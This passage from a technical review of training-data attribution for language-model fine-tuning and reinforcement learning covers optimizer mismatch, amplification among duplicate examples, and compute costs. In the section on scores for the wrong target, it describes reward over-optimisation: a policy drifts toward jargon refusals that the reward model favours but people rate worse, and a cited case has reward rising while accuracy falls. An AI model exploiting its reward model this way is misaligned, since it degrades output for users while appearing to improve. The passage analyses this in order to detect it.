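Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, but the paper's percentage gains can be misleading. The largest, 500 per cent, is the rise from 0.015 to 0.090 in the first row, and 0.090 is still nearly useless. SGD-influence was more accurate when the team trained small networks with plain gradient descent, so the gain comes from matching the optimizer, not from a generally better formula.

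The remaining error comes mostly from the straight-line approximation and grows with the learning rate and the number of steps after the deletion. When doubling the training data lengthened GPT-2's training from 48 to 96 steps, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at the higher learning rate, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at the lower one. The Llama runs were also short. By the listed settings they lasted 64 steps, so the learning rate, which was set to rise over the first 100, never reached the values in the table. CROPI's reinforcement learning runs, by comparison, lasted 1,000 steps.

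Deng and colleagues offer two remedies for this error. One is a formula that estimates how far each score can be trusted, without retraining. At every step it adds an error of roughly

learning rate × (d²/√v + c²/v)

where d is the size of the difference that the deletion has made to the parameters so far, and c is the resulting change in the gradient. On small image networks, its rank correlation with the true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

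The other remedy is to look less far ahead, selecting training examples by their estimated effect on validation loss a few steps later. The team found that the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. When they fine-tuned all of Llama 3.2-1B's parameters on half of each batch, looking two steps ahead gave a test perplexity of 1.89, compared with 1.96 for scores calculated over a whole earlier run. This fits with RINSE's results, where longer windows stopped helping after four or five rounds.

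The same mismatch may partly explain why RL-IF's scores were inaccurate on Ant, where training used Adam, though Deng and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

### Two copies of the same response

Adding up individual scores can fail even if every score is exactly right. Suppose the policy with one logit samples a group of eight responses, of which two are correct and identical. With a learning rate of 1, GRPO raises the logit by 0.433. If we delete one of the two and average over the remaining seven, the logit still rises by 0.350. If we delete both, every remaining reward is the same and the logit doesn't move. Deleting either copy alone therefore reduces the increase by 0.083, but deleting both reduces it by 0.433, which is much more than the 0.166 we get by adding their scores.

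Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this *amplification* and give an exact formula for linear regression. Let h be the leverage of a data point, which measures how strongly the model's prediction at that point depends on the point's own label. For c identical copies,

effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

With two copies and a leverage of 0.01, the ratio is 2.02, so adding up the scores works well. With a leverage of 0.45, the ratio is 11. High leverage is most likely for rare topics, for example when only two near-identical preference pairs train the chatbot to refuse requests about robbing banks.

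The opposite, *cancellation*, can also occur. Removing either of two points alone may raise the target more than removing both does, so a filter that drops both does worse than a filter that drops one.

A partial solution is to remove the highest-ranked item, recalculate all the scores, and repeat. This worked better than using fixed scores in the paper's experiments, including some with neural networks, but it takes more computing. It can also fail. In a five-point example from *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), the procedure first removes the point with the largest individual effect and can't put it back, but the most influential set of three doesn't contain that point.

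*Most Influential Subset Selection* also questions the LDS, because the LDS tests predictions made by adding up scores. A method can easily get a high LDS and still miss the combined effect of a cluster of similar pairs. If each subset leaves out a random half of the data, two particular pairs are both missing from about a quarter of the subsets, but ten are all missing from only about one in a thousand. The test would then hardly ever show what happens without the whole cluster, even if those ten pairs together had taught the chatbot to give its therapy advice.

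### Accurate scores for the wrong target

None of these tests can show whether the target function measures what people want. Suppose the policy refuses the bank request in plain language half the time and in jargon the other half. People would rate the plain refusal 1.0 and the jargon 0.4, but the reward model gives them 1.0 and 1.5. With a learning rate of 1, training on one jargon response, which has an advantage of 0.25, raises the share of refusals in jargon from 50 to 53.1 per cent.

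| Target | Effect of training on the jargon response |
|---|---|
| Average score from the reward model | +0.016 |
| Average rating from people | −0.019 |

An attribution score of +0.016 exactly predicts the response's effect on the method's target, and retraining without the response would confirm this, even though the response made the chatbot worse.

*Reward over-optimisation* is the general form of this problem. Training keeps raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. The disagreement between Bai and colleagues' two reward models was a sign of it. Rewards computed by programs can also be over-optimised. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training with verifiable rewards on small budgets, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Influence scores for that reward would have rated the responses that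 raised it as helpful. This is one practitioner's experience, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so a target that is adequate early in training can be misleading later. A test of the scores in the first few rounds wouldn't detect this.

One could check the scores by calculating them twice, once with the reward model and once with human ratings. Responses with positive scores under the reward model and negative scores under the human ratings may be cases of reward model exploitation, like the jargon response in the table.

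### Memory, computing time and model size

Exact step-by-step attribution is far from feasible for a large language model. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a batch of 64 examples, storing every example's gradient in 16-bit numbers takes about a terabyte per update. AdamW-influence also uses a matrix with about 2 × 10²⁰ entries, three times the square of the number of parameters.

Deng and colleagues therefore keep only a random subset of the parameters. If they kept 4,096, the matrix would have about 50 million entries. They can't use ordinary random projection because it mixes the parameters, and AdamW scales each one separately. For language models, they average the scores from ten random subsets to reduce noise. With the same number of parameters kept, AdamW-influence needs about three times as much working memory and computation as SGD-influence.

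Shortening the gradients can reduce accuracy too. *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings* (2026) shows that TRAK's random projection can introduce substantial errors, especially when the shortened gradients have far fewer entries than the model has parameters. TRAK's exact ranking of the training data can then differ considerably from the true one.

The table compares the sizes of models in different kinds of experiments.

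| What the researchers did | Model |
|---|---|
| Computed influence functions for a language model with fixed training data | 52 billion parameters |
| Scored preference pairs for a reward model or DPO | 8 billion parameters |
| Selected prompts for reinforcement learning | 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Filtered rollouts with InfOES | 7 billion parameters |
| Compared scores with single removals in supervised fine-tuning | 1 billion parameters |
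| Compared scores with removals in reinforcement learning, using new rollouts | Small policies for games and simulated robots |

Researchers have computed scores for much larger models than they have checked by removing training examples. The check on the 1-billion-parameter model covered only 50 training examples, and the study's experiments took about 400 hours in total on A100 processors. Jiao and colleagues add that small differences in software and training setup can noticeably change a language model's results, making it hard to compare attribution methods tested by different teams.
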